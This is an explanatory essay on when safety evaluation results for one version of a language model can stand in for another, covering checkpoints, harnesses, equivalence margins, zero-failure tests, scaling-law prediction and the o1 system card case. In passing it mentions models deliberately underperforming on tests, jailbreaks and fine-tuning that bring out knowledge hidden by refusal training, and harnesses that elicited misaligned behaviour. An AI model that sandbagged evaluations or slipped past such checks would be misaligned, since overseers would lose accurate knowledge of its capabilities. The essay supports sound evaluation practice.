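# When Evaluation Results for One AI Model Can Stand In for Another Version of It

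## What counts as a model variant, and what a test result describes

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights and software that uses them to produce text. Training sets the weights. Before releasing a model, developers test it for things such as skills that could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they publish many of the results. Company boards, government institutes and customers then read those results as a description of the model they are about to approve, oversee or use.

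Each test, however, runs on one version of a model, while the model name reported with the results often covers several. In August 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released the month before, inside ChatGPT. Users of its coding product Codex and of ChatGPT Work stayed on the July version. Two distinct models then shared one name, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for the update, labels them by month of release. A variant is any version of a model that differs from another in its weights, its settings, or the safeguards and tools around it. The two releases of Sol are variants of each other, and many other variants never get a public label.

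### How one name comes to cover many objects

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Throughout both stages, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints or snapshots. Early checkpoints can be poor test subjects. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that a benchmark may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, which is further training on more specific material.

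Post-training can also produce several versions of a model. Developers often keep a helpful-only version, trained to follow requests but not to refuse any. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions such a version, and attributes the card's results to the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise. Towards the end of training, the developer picks release candidates, the checkpoints that might ship. Outside testers may receive more than one of these versions. According to OpenAI's answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates.

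The copy that runs on the company's servers can differ again. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory and money but shifts the weights slightly through rounding. The developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's first message. The developer also adds protective layers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes classifiers, which are small models that monitor the main model's internal activity and can stop an answer midway. It also describes filters that block unsafe output in real time and automated systems that look for suspicious patterns across conversations. Sometimes a protective layer changes which model replies. The DeepLearning.AI article *Behold Mythos!* explains that a flagged request to Claude Fable 5 can go to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

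A model can keep changing after its release. OpenAI's August document includes scores for three successive versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier default model in ChatGPT. The scores are the share of responses free of disallowed content. OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the scores do not estimate error rates in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update |
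|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 |
| Sexual content | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| Self-harm, in long simulated conversations | 0.839 | 0.852 | 0.967 |

Some of these changes may be noise, since repeated runs vary, but the rise on gore is hard to explain that way. By July, OpenAI had already replaced the model in the first column twice, so anyone who quoted those results then as facts about "GPT-5.5 Instant" would have been describing an older version. In its own comparison tables, OpenAI takes figures for older models from their latest versions, so they may differ from the figures it published at launch.

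Customers who build software on these models face the same ambiguity. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to a newer version, while others identify one fixed snapshot. These terms differ between providers. The software developer Schmalbach advises customers to pin a version when a change in behaviour would require investigation or approval.

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one name or generation, whether or not they share weights. GPT-5.6, for example, is a family of three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, which differ in capability and cost. A derivative model is made from another model's weights or outputs. Its maker may fine-tune or quantize the original, merge its weights with those of another model, or train a new model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Anyone can make a derivative of a model whose weights are public.

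### Weights, settings and surrounding safeguards

These differences fall into three kinds. The first is a change to the weights, which strictly speaking produces a different model. Another month of post-training, a customer's fine-tuning and the rounding in quantization all do this. The second is a change to run-time settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers (its reasoning effort), how many attempts it makes in parallel, or which tools it can call. These changes leave the weights as they were. The third is a change only to the safeguards around the model, such as loosening a classifier for vetted customers.

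These categories overlap. Refusal training is a safeguard that works by changing the weights, and a system prompt is a run-time setting that can also serve as a safeguard. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its claude.ai website, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, in both single exchanges and longer conversations. Separating changes to the weights from other changes is still useful, because a model with unchanged weights cannot have learned anything new since the test, though it may well act differently.

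### Capability, propensity and the strength of safeguards

How much a change matters depends on what the test measured. Capability is what a model can do when somebody prompts and equips it well. Propensity is what it tends to do when it has a choice, such as whether it oversteps a user's instructions. Safeguards are the refusal training, classifiers, monitoring and access limits that developers use to prevent harmful use or behaviour, and a test of their strength measures how hard an attacker must work to get past them. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance covers capability and leaves alignment (whether a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend) and the effectiveness of safeguards to separate methods.

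Removing refusal training leaves a model's capabilities roughly unchanged, but the model complies far more readily and loses one layer of protection. A model that has learned to decline questions about pathogens usually still has the relevant knowledge in its weights, and a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around refusals) or basic fine-tuning can bring it out. The Forum therefore recommends that developers measure dangerous capabilities on versions with reduced refusals.

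On OpenAI's test of hands-on biological knowledge, a refusal counts as a wrong answer, so a more cautious variant would appear less knowledgeable. OpenAI therefore also reports what each score would be if every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer counted as a success. By that count, the August version of GPT-5.6 Luna reached 82.97%, above OpenAI's warning threshold of 80%. This adjustment overestimates what the model knows, since it would presumably have got some of those questions wrong, but overestimating is safer than underestimating when testing for dangerous knowledge.

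Reasoning effort works differently, because it can change capability directly. In August OpenAI ran its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning settings, which account for the vast majority of use, and its capability evaluations at the highest, to find the upper bound. Each choice is reasonable, but together they mean that the safety scores describe one variant and the capability scores another. A user who selects the highest setting gets the capability that OpenAI measured, but the safety scores come from the lowest settings. OpenAI also ran the tests for disallowed content without the product's system-level safeguards, so those scores describe the model and not what a ChatGPT user would see.

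### A score belongs to a model in a setup

The harness, which many researchers call a scaffold, is the software around a model in a test, including its tools, memory, prompts and retry rules. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), the harness assembles the text that the model receives, classifies the output as an answer, a tool call or a malformed string, runs the tools, handles errors, compresses the record when it grows too long, and determines when to stop. All of these steps affect the result. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in one standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. The paper contrasts such gaps with the two to four points that researchers commonly report as a meaningful advance between models. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a wider gap on GAIA,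 a benchmark for AI assistants, where a Claude Opus model scored 56% in its worst harness and 84% in its best on the same tasks.

The harness mattered much less in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) than on GAIA. That study ran three models with public weights on 642 coding tasks in three harnesses. The task explained 32% of the variance in success or failure, the model 2.7%, and the harness 0.3%. Because a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of at most 0.25, these shares correspond to standard deviations of up to about 8 percentage points between models and 3 points between harnesses. However, one of the three models, Inkling, did 5.8 to 7.5 points worse in one harness than in the other two.

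The size of the effect appears to depend on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different harnesses agree in their ranking of the same models, with higher values meaning closer agreement. The estimate was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 on OnlineMind2Web, where the uncertainty was wide (0.004 to 0.577). The paper also found that a harness can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. This matters for safety testing, where the concern may be one dangerous task rather than the average. The paper recommends using several harnesses to judge a model, and treating the harness as part of what is being tested when judging a product.

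Changing only the prompt can reverse the ranking of model variants. *Augur* (2026) tested three checkpoints of the Qwen3 models on a decision task with five permitted answers. They scored between 54.5% and 72.7% with the finished application's prompt. Accuracy fell sharply with a generic prompt because the models gave answers outside the permitted five. The larger fine-tuned checkpoint scored highest with the application's prompt but lowest, at 0%, with the generic one. Fine-tuning had tied its output format to one prompt, so a tester with only the generic prompt could easily have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the ability to do the task.

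Results from tests of behaviour also depend on the setup. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models both directly and inside several harnesses, and found that the harnesses' effect on measured safety varied by benchmark. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took on the behaviour each harness was designed to bring out, in one case reaching the maximum score in all 12 transcripts. Twelve is a small sample, and the harnesses were built to have this effect, so the result shows that propensity can depend on the setup, but not how often it does in ordinary products.

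The number of attempts is the last ingredient. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If a model solves a task one time in ten, its chance of solving it at least once is 10% in one attempt, 34% in four and 81% in sixteen. Testers write these measures as pass@1, pass@4 and so on. OpenAI's August document uses pass@1 over three runs for attacks on web applications, because OpenAI wanted to know how consistently the model succeeds. It uses pass@4 for a protein-binding test and at least one success in sixteen trials for simulated network intrusions. Each convention is valid, but a reader comparing two variants has to check that both were scored with the same one.

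### Who reads the results, and for what decision

Developers publish most such results in a system card, a document that accompanies a release and describes the tests, their outcomes and the safeguards. Strictly, a model card describes only the model, but people use the two terms interchangeably. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, for example, uses both for a single document of more than 200 pages.

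The readers with the most immediate decision to make work at the company developing the model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold may not be released until safeguards sufficiently reduce the associated risks, and one that reaches a "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Anthropic also uses findings from external testers in its risk determinations and launch decisions. Outside the company, customers use system cards to choose a model and commentators use them to check the developer's claims.

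A system card is tied to a date, but developers do revise cards, and one model's card can include results for another. OpenAI has described system cards as covering safety metrics "at launch", in a statement that appears in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected health scores in its card for GPT-6 Astra after finding a misconfigured evaluation, and added an appendix on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a further addendum to the Astra card, for GPT-6.1 Terra.

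### The inference from A to B

Nobody tests every variant, so decisions about untested variants rely on results from tested ones. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with different safeguards. At launch, it reported a low level of misaligned behaviour for Mythos 5 and inferred a similar level for Fable 5 because both use the same underlying model. OpenAI did not run its tests of AI self-improvement on the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol because that version had shown similar capabilities to the July version on several other evaluations. These two inferences can fail in different ways, because Anthropic relied on identical weights and OpenAI relied on similar scores.

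In both cases the company tested one model, the reference model, and used the result as evidence about a variant it had not tested. This is a transfer of results, and it raises two questions. What can one conclude about the capability, propensities or safeguards of an untested variant B from a result for model A, obtained with a particular harness, prompt and number of attempts? How much could B differ from A before the decision would have to change?

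## The argument from a tested model to an untested one

Carrying a result over from a tested model A to an untested variant B takes an argument with four premises:

1. The result is valid for A.
2. Whoever draws the inference knows how B differs from A.
3. That difference moves the measured property by no more than some margin.
4. The margin is small compared with the distance between A's result and the threshold at which the decision would change.

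The measured property can be a capability, a propensity or the strength of a safeguard. Before testing, a careful tester works out how much the two models could differ on that property without changing the decision, and commits to that number. Statisticians call it an equivalence margin.

Suppose that A solves 30 of 200 hacking tasks, and that its developer would add safeguards to any model able to solve 30% of such tasks. A scored 15%, and with only 200 tasks its true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%. If B is at most 5 points better than A, it solves at most about 24%, and the decision stands. With a threshold of 20%, the same evidence would not be enough. In symbols, the inference goes through when

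*a* + *e* + *m* < *T*,

where *a* is A's score, *e* an allowance for measurement error, *m* the margin and *T* the threshold.

### Objections to the premises

A score can be badly wrong even for the model that produced it. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, scored one model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using two rules for extracting the final answer. The same output scored 23.2% with one rule and 56.6% with the other. A low score may also reflect refusals or deliberate underperformance, and the Frontier Model Forum advises developers to check for both. Even a sound result becomes outdated as people find better prompts and tools after a release.

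Some of these errors cancel in a comparison between two models. If one faulty rule scores both, the gap between them may still be roughly right, unless the models format their answers differently and the rule penalizes only one of them. The errors don't cancel in a comparison with a threshold, which uses A's score directly. For threshold comparisons, the Frontier Model Forum suggests leaving room for better techniques, or treating a result as valid for a limited time.

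The objection to the premise about the difference is that developers know what they did to a model but not necessarily how it affected the model's behaviour. Nobody can tell which abilities changed by inspecting billions of changed weights, and outsiders often do not even know what the developer did. However, the premise requires only a description of the change that is good enough to identify which properties could have changed, and therefore which tests to repeat. If a developer loosened a classifier and did nothing else, the model's knowledge of chemistry is the same as before. If the developer ran another month of post-training and describes it only as "improvements", the premise fails and B needs to be tested as a new model.

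The third premise is usually the hardest to defend. A tester who had already run the expensive test on B would not need A's result, so evidence that A and B are similar tends to come from other, cheaper tests. OpenAI's inference about self-improvement in the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol relied on evidence of this kind. But a small difference on one property does not guarantee a small difference on another. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed copies of six small models with their originals. Nine of the copies would probably have passed a check of text quality alone, because their quality held steady or improved, but their refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points.

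One answer is to measure the property directly on B, even with a small sample. Another is to show beforehand that the quick test tracks the full one. Kadadekar built such a screen from changes in the wording of refusals. It flagged all nine copies and a tenth, borderline one, and put 23 of the 45 in a low-risk group. The screen was fitted to those same 45 copies, so how well it works on others is unknown. It is meant to identify which copies most need a direct safety test. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are trying automated metrics to confirm that late changes to a model stay within acceptable bounds, but calls these techniques "not yet reliable".

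The distance from a model to a threshold is hard to measure because thresholds usually concern harm in the world, such as whether a model would significantly help a novice to make a weapon, while evaluations give results in benchmark points. No one has an exact way to convert between the two. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that extrapolation becomes less reliable as a model approaches a threshold, where a small gain on a benchmark could mean real progress towards danger. It also notes that a model with a new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate assessment even if it scores lower on the existing benchmarks.

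An exact conversion is unnecessary if the model is so far from the threshold that even a large measurement error would not bring it close. Close to the threshold, it is sensible to test B. Some developers also decide in advance to run a fuller assessment after a certain rise in scores or a certain amount of time, regardless of how distant the threshold appears.

### Four forms of the inference

The argument is simplest when B has the same weights and settings as A, but even then their answers can differ. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions with identical commands, and 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On different hardware, 2.7% changed. The answers changed because the order in which a computer adds numbers affects rounding, and the small errors accumulate as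 the model generates text. Overall accuracy moved by no more than 0.14 points, so A's results are a good guide to B's average accuracy and a slightly less good guide to its individual answers.

Two systems can also be identical only in part. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same weights but have different safeguards, and one cannot determine from the weights alone how that difference affects what users see.

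Equivalence within a margin is the form of the argument to use when A and B differ but the tester has evidence that the difference is small. It depends heavily on the third premise, and its statistics are easy to get wrong.

A tester can also look for an upper bound by testing a variant that is more dangerous than B in the relevant respect. If a helpful-only model cannot complete a task even with good tools and prompts, a version of the same model with refusal training probably cannot either. The tester then needs to know only which of the two is more dangerous, not by how much. Worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a model to be as harmful as possible before testing it, applies the same idea to models whose weights are public.

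The same logic applies between model generations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer can show that a new model poses acceptable risk if it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards. A new model can also pass if it is about as capable as a model that particular safeguards made safe, and it has similar safeguards. The EU's test for "similarly safe or safer" models also relies on this kind of comparison. An upper bound fails if the tested model is less capable than the untested one. For example, a helpful-only model made from an early checkpoint may be less capable than the model that ships.

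The last form is statistical prediction, in which the tester estimates B's result from the results of many other models. It requires the least testing of B and generally leaves the most uncertainty.

### Why "no significant difference" is not equivalence

Suppose someone also runs the 200 hacking tasks on B, and B solves 34 (17%) to A's 30 (15%). A standard significance test gives a p-value of about 0.6, so the difference is not significant, but this does not show that the models are equivalent. A significant difference is even harder to find with fewer tasks, so if failing to find one were enough to establish equivalence, a tester could establish it by running very few tasks.

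The confidence interval shows what the data can rule out. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 90% interval for the difference is

(*p*_B − *p*_A) ± 1.645 × √[ *p*_A(1 − *p*_A)/*n* + *p*_B(1 − *p*_B)/*n* ],

which comes to 2 ± 6 points, or about −4 to +8. B might be slightly worse than A, or it might be 8 points better at hacking.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the models differ by at least the margin unless the data show otherwise. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of 5 points, one test has to rule out that B is 5 or more points better, and the other that it is 5 or more points worse. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, both pass exactly when the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5. Here the lower end of the interval is above −5 but the upper end is not below +5, so the tester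 has not established equivalence.

With the same two rates, it would take roughly 800 tasks per model to shrink the interval to 2 ± 3 points, which just fits. A prudent tester would plan for more, because if the true difference is 2 points, the observed difference will be larger about half the time and the test will fail. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,850 tasks per model.

Few published evaluations of compressed models are this large. Singh collected 309 comparisons between compressed Llama models and their originals, all published by one vendor. At a margin of 2 points, 17.2% showed equivalence, 6.1% showed a detectable difference, and 77.7% were inconclusive. The shares add up to more than 100% because a difference can be detectable and still lie within the margin. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None stated a margin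 in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number taken from the evaluation's own results. Many of these claims may well be correct, but readers have no standard to check them against.

The opposite mistake is to treat any statistically significant difference as important. With their 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Kübler and colleagues could detect an accuracy loss as small as 0.3 points. *NOLLI* (2026) compared each model's results on its English and Korean puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. The difference was statistically significant for four models, but it never exceeded 4.8 points, and all twelve models passed the equivalence test.

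Whether 10 points is a reasonable margin depends on how the result will be used. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a 5-point margin to compare eight models it had grouped together, on the grounds that the gap to another group was 30 to 48 points. That is a good argument for someone choosing which model to buy, but it would not justify 5 points in a test of dangerous capabilities, where the margin has to be based on the distance to a threshold. Halving the margin also quadruples the number of tasks needed.

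### Running both models on the same tasks

The calculation above treats the two runs as if they used separate tasks. Normally both models face the same ones, and they tend to succeed and fail together. Tasks that both solve, or that both fail, contribute nothing to the difference between their scores. Kübler and colleagues give the variance of the difference over *n* shared tasks as

[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ] / *n*,

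where *b* is the share of tasks that only A solves and *c* the share that only B solves.

Suppose that A and B disagree on 20 of the 200 tasks, with 12 solved only by B and 8 only by A. B still solves 34 tasks in total and A still solves 30. The 90% interval narrows to between −1.7 and +5.7 points, so its upper end is just outside the 5-point margin. About 300 shared tasks would be enough to bring the interval within the margin.

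| Design | Tasks for the interval to just fit | Tasks for an 80% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks for each model | about 800 per model | about 1,850 per model |
| Shared tasks, models disagree on 10% | about 300 | about 680 |

The saving depends on how often the models disagree, which has little to do with how hard the tasks are. In Singh's data, original and compressed models typically disagreed on 14.0% of questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on 4.8% in GPQA, a harder set of science questions. For a margin of 2 points, Singh calculates that MMLU requires 2,164 questions and GPQA 749. These figures are somewhat low, because Singh's formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two statistical tests. Singh says they give truly equal models an 80% chance of passing, but the chance of passing both tests is about 60%. Reaching 80% would take nearly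 40% more questions.

Testers can also save work by leaving out tasks on which the models almost never disagree. Kübler and colleagues ran one model ten times with some added randomness on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 whose outcome never changed. Removing these questions left a test just over half as long that kept most of the disagreements caused by compression. But the same number of disagreements is a larger share of a shorter test, so a 5-point margin on the full set must be widened for the reduced set.

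Testing both versions on the same tasks also shows changes that the total scores hide. Of the 1,707 comparisons in Singh's full collection, 145 had the same score before and after compression, but in 128 of those the model had gained some correct answers and lost others. In the most extreme case, with 198 questions, 17% went from right to wrong and 17% from wrong to right. These changes might not matter to someone comparing chatbots for general use, but the newly solved tasks could be the ones that matter to a safety tester, so a report should list the changed tasks alongside the average.

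### Small changes add up

Each version of a model can be equivalent to the one before it, but the last can differ substantially from the first. Suppose a developer updates a fully assessed model five times, and each update raises its score on dangerous tasks by 2 points. If the equivalence margin is 3 points, and there are enough tasks to measure the change precisely, each update passes when the developer compares it with the previous version. But after the fifth update, the model scores 10 points higher than the assessed version.

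Medical statisticians call a similar problem bio-creep, in which products gradually get worse even though each is acceptable compared with the one before it. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a regulator that approves successive updates to medical software. Bio-creep occurred regularly under policies that did not control the overall rate of error. Two policies that did control it limited bio-creep and still approved most of the beneficial updates they would have approved without that control.

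A developer can avoid the steady drift in the example by comparing every update with the version that had the full assessment. The first update is then 2 points away and passes, while the second is 4 points away and fails. Repeated testing also makes a false pass more likely. An update whose true difference is exactly at the margin has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and over five such updates the chance of at least one false pass is about 23%. Developers who update every month therefore need either a stricter test each time or a full assessment at regular intervals.

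### Tests with no failures

Tests of propensity and of safeguards often end without any failures, and it is easy to infer too much from that result. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that gives no failures at least 5% of the time is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 0 failures in 300 trials, the true rate could be as high as about 1%, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million conversations.

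Finding no failures in either of two models is weak evidence that they are alike. Suppose model A fails once in 10,000 trials on average and model B once in 200. B fails fifty times as often, yet it has a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, compared with 97% for A. To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 independent trials with no failures. Three hundred rewordings of ten scenarios may provide little more evidence than ten trials if the model treats every wording alike.

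One option is to use prompts hard enough that both models sometimes fail, as OpenAI does in its tests for disallowed content. Testers can then compare the models' failure rates, but they have to assume that the model that does better on hard prompts also does better on easy ones.

### Predicting a variant from other models

Statistical prediction builds on scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. A traditional scaling law relates error to the amount of training computation within one family of models, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. The line is hard to fit because most families have only a few sizes, and a line fitted to one family may not fit another.

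In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto analysed the scores of 77 existing models from 21 families on standard benchmarks. Three numbers per model accounted for about 97% of the variation in scores, and the first alone accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers interpreted the three as general ability, reasoning and programming. Within a family, the first number rises steadily with the logarithm of training computation, but families differ in how much ability they get from the same computation.

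The prediction itself has two steps. The researcher first computes the three numbers for each model from its benchmark scores. Then the researcher fits an S-shaped curve that relates a weighted sum of these numbers to success on the task of interest:

success rate ≈ σ(*w*₁*S*₁ + *w*₂*S*₂ + *w*₃*S*₃ + *c*).

Here *S*₁ to *S*₃ are the three numbers, *w*₁ to *w*₃ and *c* are fitted constants, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. For a new model, the researcher needs only its scores on the standard benchmarks. Outsiders can therefore apply the method to closed models, even though companies often keep the amount of training computation secret.

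Ruan and colleagues tested the approach by fitting curves to 47 weaker models and predicting the performance of 30 stronger ones. They could often predict the point at which models would go from near-random to high performance on tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable. In most of these tests, their predictions were better than ones based on training computation. They also predicted GPT-4's overall score on two benchmarks for AI agents from the scores of much weaker models. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, and the formulas predicted results reasonably well on most tasks.

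In a harder version of the agent test, with fewer models to learn from, the predictions were somewhat too low, which is the more dangerous error for safety decisions because it underestimates what a model can do. To predict from a single family, Ruan and colleagues typically needed at least five models, so the GPT-5.6 family, with three, would be too small. Even then, each of the two families they tried gave an accurate forecast for one task and a poor one for another. The study does not cover propensities, fine-tuned variants or heavy use of computation at run time, and it does not account for benchmark questions that leak into training data.

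A later paper, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), trained a neural network to predict a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and from how well it predicts individual pieces of text. Over 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for a conventional scaling law. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one prediction in 20 would still be off by more than 5 points with the neural network, and about one in four with the scaling law. The paper also notes that some abilities level off or decline as models grow, so a larger model's score is not always a safe upper bound for a smaller sibling's.

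Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws and found that, other things being equal, models of similar size make the best basis for a prediction. A single model with the same architecture is often enough if the rest of the formula is estimated from other model families. They also found considerable variation between models that differ only in the random seed used in training. Their laws predict loss, which measures how well a model predicts text but doesn't directly measure any particular skill. On this evidence, prediction is useful for deciding which variants to test first. For a variant near a threshold, an error of several points is too large for a prediction to replace the test.

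### Which way the stand-in errs

A wrong inference is usually worse when it makes the released model look safer than it is. This can happen because the stand-in is weaker and fails at a dangerous task that the released model can do, or because the stand-in is less inclined to behave badly. The opposite error may lead a developer to add safeguards that the model does not need, which costs money and inconveniences users. The Frontier Model Forum reasons similarly when it says that developers may prefer to include too many models for further assessment.

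A tester can therefore focus on one side of the margin. In the hacking example, B being 10 points worse than A would not matter for safety, so the tester could drop the test for that side. The comparison would still fail, because the interval extends past the upper end of the margin.

A model or setting that is the cautious choice for testing one property can be the wrong choice for another. A helpful-only model suits tests of capability, but it complies with harmful requests far more readily than the released model does. There is no general reason to expect it to be better or worse at staying within a user's instructions. High reasoning effort is usually the cautious setting for capability, but a tester cannot assume the same for behaviour. A developer who wants cautious results on both capability and propensity may need two different stand-ins, and must report which one produced each result.

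## Earlier checkpoints and versions standing in for the released model

Safety testing takes weeks, and training often continues while the testers work. Outside experts who start on a model in October may still be writing up their findings in December, when the developer releases a later checkpoint. Some of the published results then come from a checkpoint that was never released. The two checkpoints usually share a base model (the weights after pretraining) and differ only by some extra post-training, but that training may still affect the results.

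### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on December 5, 2024, as the successor to o1-preview, which had come out in September. In the o1 system card, OpenAI (2024) wrote that the evaluations covered "the full family of o1 models" and that exact numbers for the production model "may vary slightly". OpenAI had used the same wording in its September card.

Readers noticed that o1 did worse than o1-preview on several tests. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Dylan Patel, who suspected that OpenAI had quantized the model too heavily or cut its thinking time. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon said instead that OpenAI had run its preparedness evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, on an earlier checkpoint that "does not follow instructions as well". Roon said the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way".

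Mowshowitz found this alarming because OpenAI had published the document alongside o1 to check o1 for dangerous capabilities, yet much of it described a weaker model. He also thought the scores were too low even for the earlier checkpoint, which suggested that the testers had not brought out its full ability. He argued that such tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a release decision needs an upper bound. On December 11 he asked OpenAI which results described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer.

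On December 19, OpenAI (2024) updated the web version of the card to name two checkpoints. The external red teaming, in which outsiders try to provoke harmful behaviour, and the preparedness evaluations used "o1-near-final-checkpoint". The tests for disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias used "o1-dec5-release", as did the tests in other languages and the tests of the model's written reasoning. Between the near-final checkpoint and the release, OpenAI improved how well the model followed instructions and formats. It called these changes incremental, noted that the base model was the same, and concluded that its earlier "frontier testing results are applicable".

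By then OpenAI had already launched an improved o1, on December 17. A footnote excludes that version from the card.

The new passage also contradicted two of Mowshowitz's guesses. He had assumed that the tests for disallowed content used an old checkpoint, but OpenAI had run them on the release. Because METR's results were so strong, he had also assumed that METR, a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, had tested the final model. It had tested an earlier checkpoint. Even someone who read the card line by line could not tell which results belonged to which model.

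### Whether the o1 results carried over

The argument's first premise, that the result is valid for the tested model, is already questionable. METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, including cases where the model failed to use its tools correctly. In a simple harness, o1 appeared to do worse than a model already on the market. METR then adapted the harness, partly by letting the system choose among six options at each step, and the model performed about as well as people given two hours per task. OpenAI described its own preparedness results as a lower bound.

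The second premise requires knowing how the two models differ. OpenAI knew, but for two weeks outsiders could only guess, as Patel did.

The third premise is where the argument is weakest, because OpenAI had changed the very trait that it blamed for some of the low scores. It had tested o1 on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. With twelve attempts at each challenge, the results were:

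| Level of challenge | o1-preview | o1, near-final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| High school | 50% | 46% |
| University | 25% | 13% |
| Professional | 16% | 13% |

OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview's better instruction following, then improved instruction following before the release. If that explanation was right, the released model should have scored higher than the table shows, but readers can't tell from the card how much higher. OpenAI justified carrying the results over by citing the kind of training it had done rather than a measured difference between the checkpoints.

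Such a change can have a large effect when many failures are spurious. Suppose a model fails 60% of a set of tasks, 70% of those failures come from mishandling tools and formats, and further training fixes half of these tool and format failures. The success rate rises from 40% to 61%, although the model has learned nothing new about the tasks themselves.

OpenAI's case is better on the fourth premise, however, because a change of that size would not necessarily alter the decision. Under its rules at the time, OpenAI could release any model that it rated Medium or below once safeguards were in place. It rated o1 Medium for persuasion and for chemical and biological threats, and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The extra training would have blocked the release only if it had raised some category to High. In one test, outside specialists sought help designing new chemical or biological weapons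 from a version without safety training. They rated 22 of 34 scenarios Medium, 12 Low and none High. The cybersecurity rating would have had to rise two levels. The margin was smaller for persuasion, where people rated o1's arguments at roughly the 80th to 90th percentile of human ones, and OpenAI would have counted anything above the 95th as clearly superhuman.

The decision to release was therefore probably sound, but the Low ratings for cybersecurity and autonomy were less certain. Mowshowitz took much the same view. He would have been surprised to learn that o1 deserved a High, but not that it deserved a Medium in more categories.

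For its next model, o3-mini, OpenAI instead named both the near-final and the launched checkpoint from the start and ran almost every test on the launched one. For the exceptions, which were red teaming and two persuasion tests with human judges, it claimed only that the "risk recommendations" remained valid. This claim is more modest than the one it made for o1 and easier to defend, since a recommendation can stay the same even if the score behind it changes.

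### Three runs in ten, then six

Comparing two checkpoints directly is better than arguing from the kind of training, but the comparison needs enough runs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, tried two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. The earlier checkpoint completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10.

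The success rate appears to have doubled. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, asks how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. There were nine successes in twenty runs. If the checkpoints were equally good, every way of distributing those nine successes over the twenty runs would be equally likely, and there are 167,960 ways. In 31,060 of them the earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer, and in another 31,060 the later one does. The two-sided p-value is therefore

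62,120 / 167,960 ≈ 0.37.

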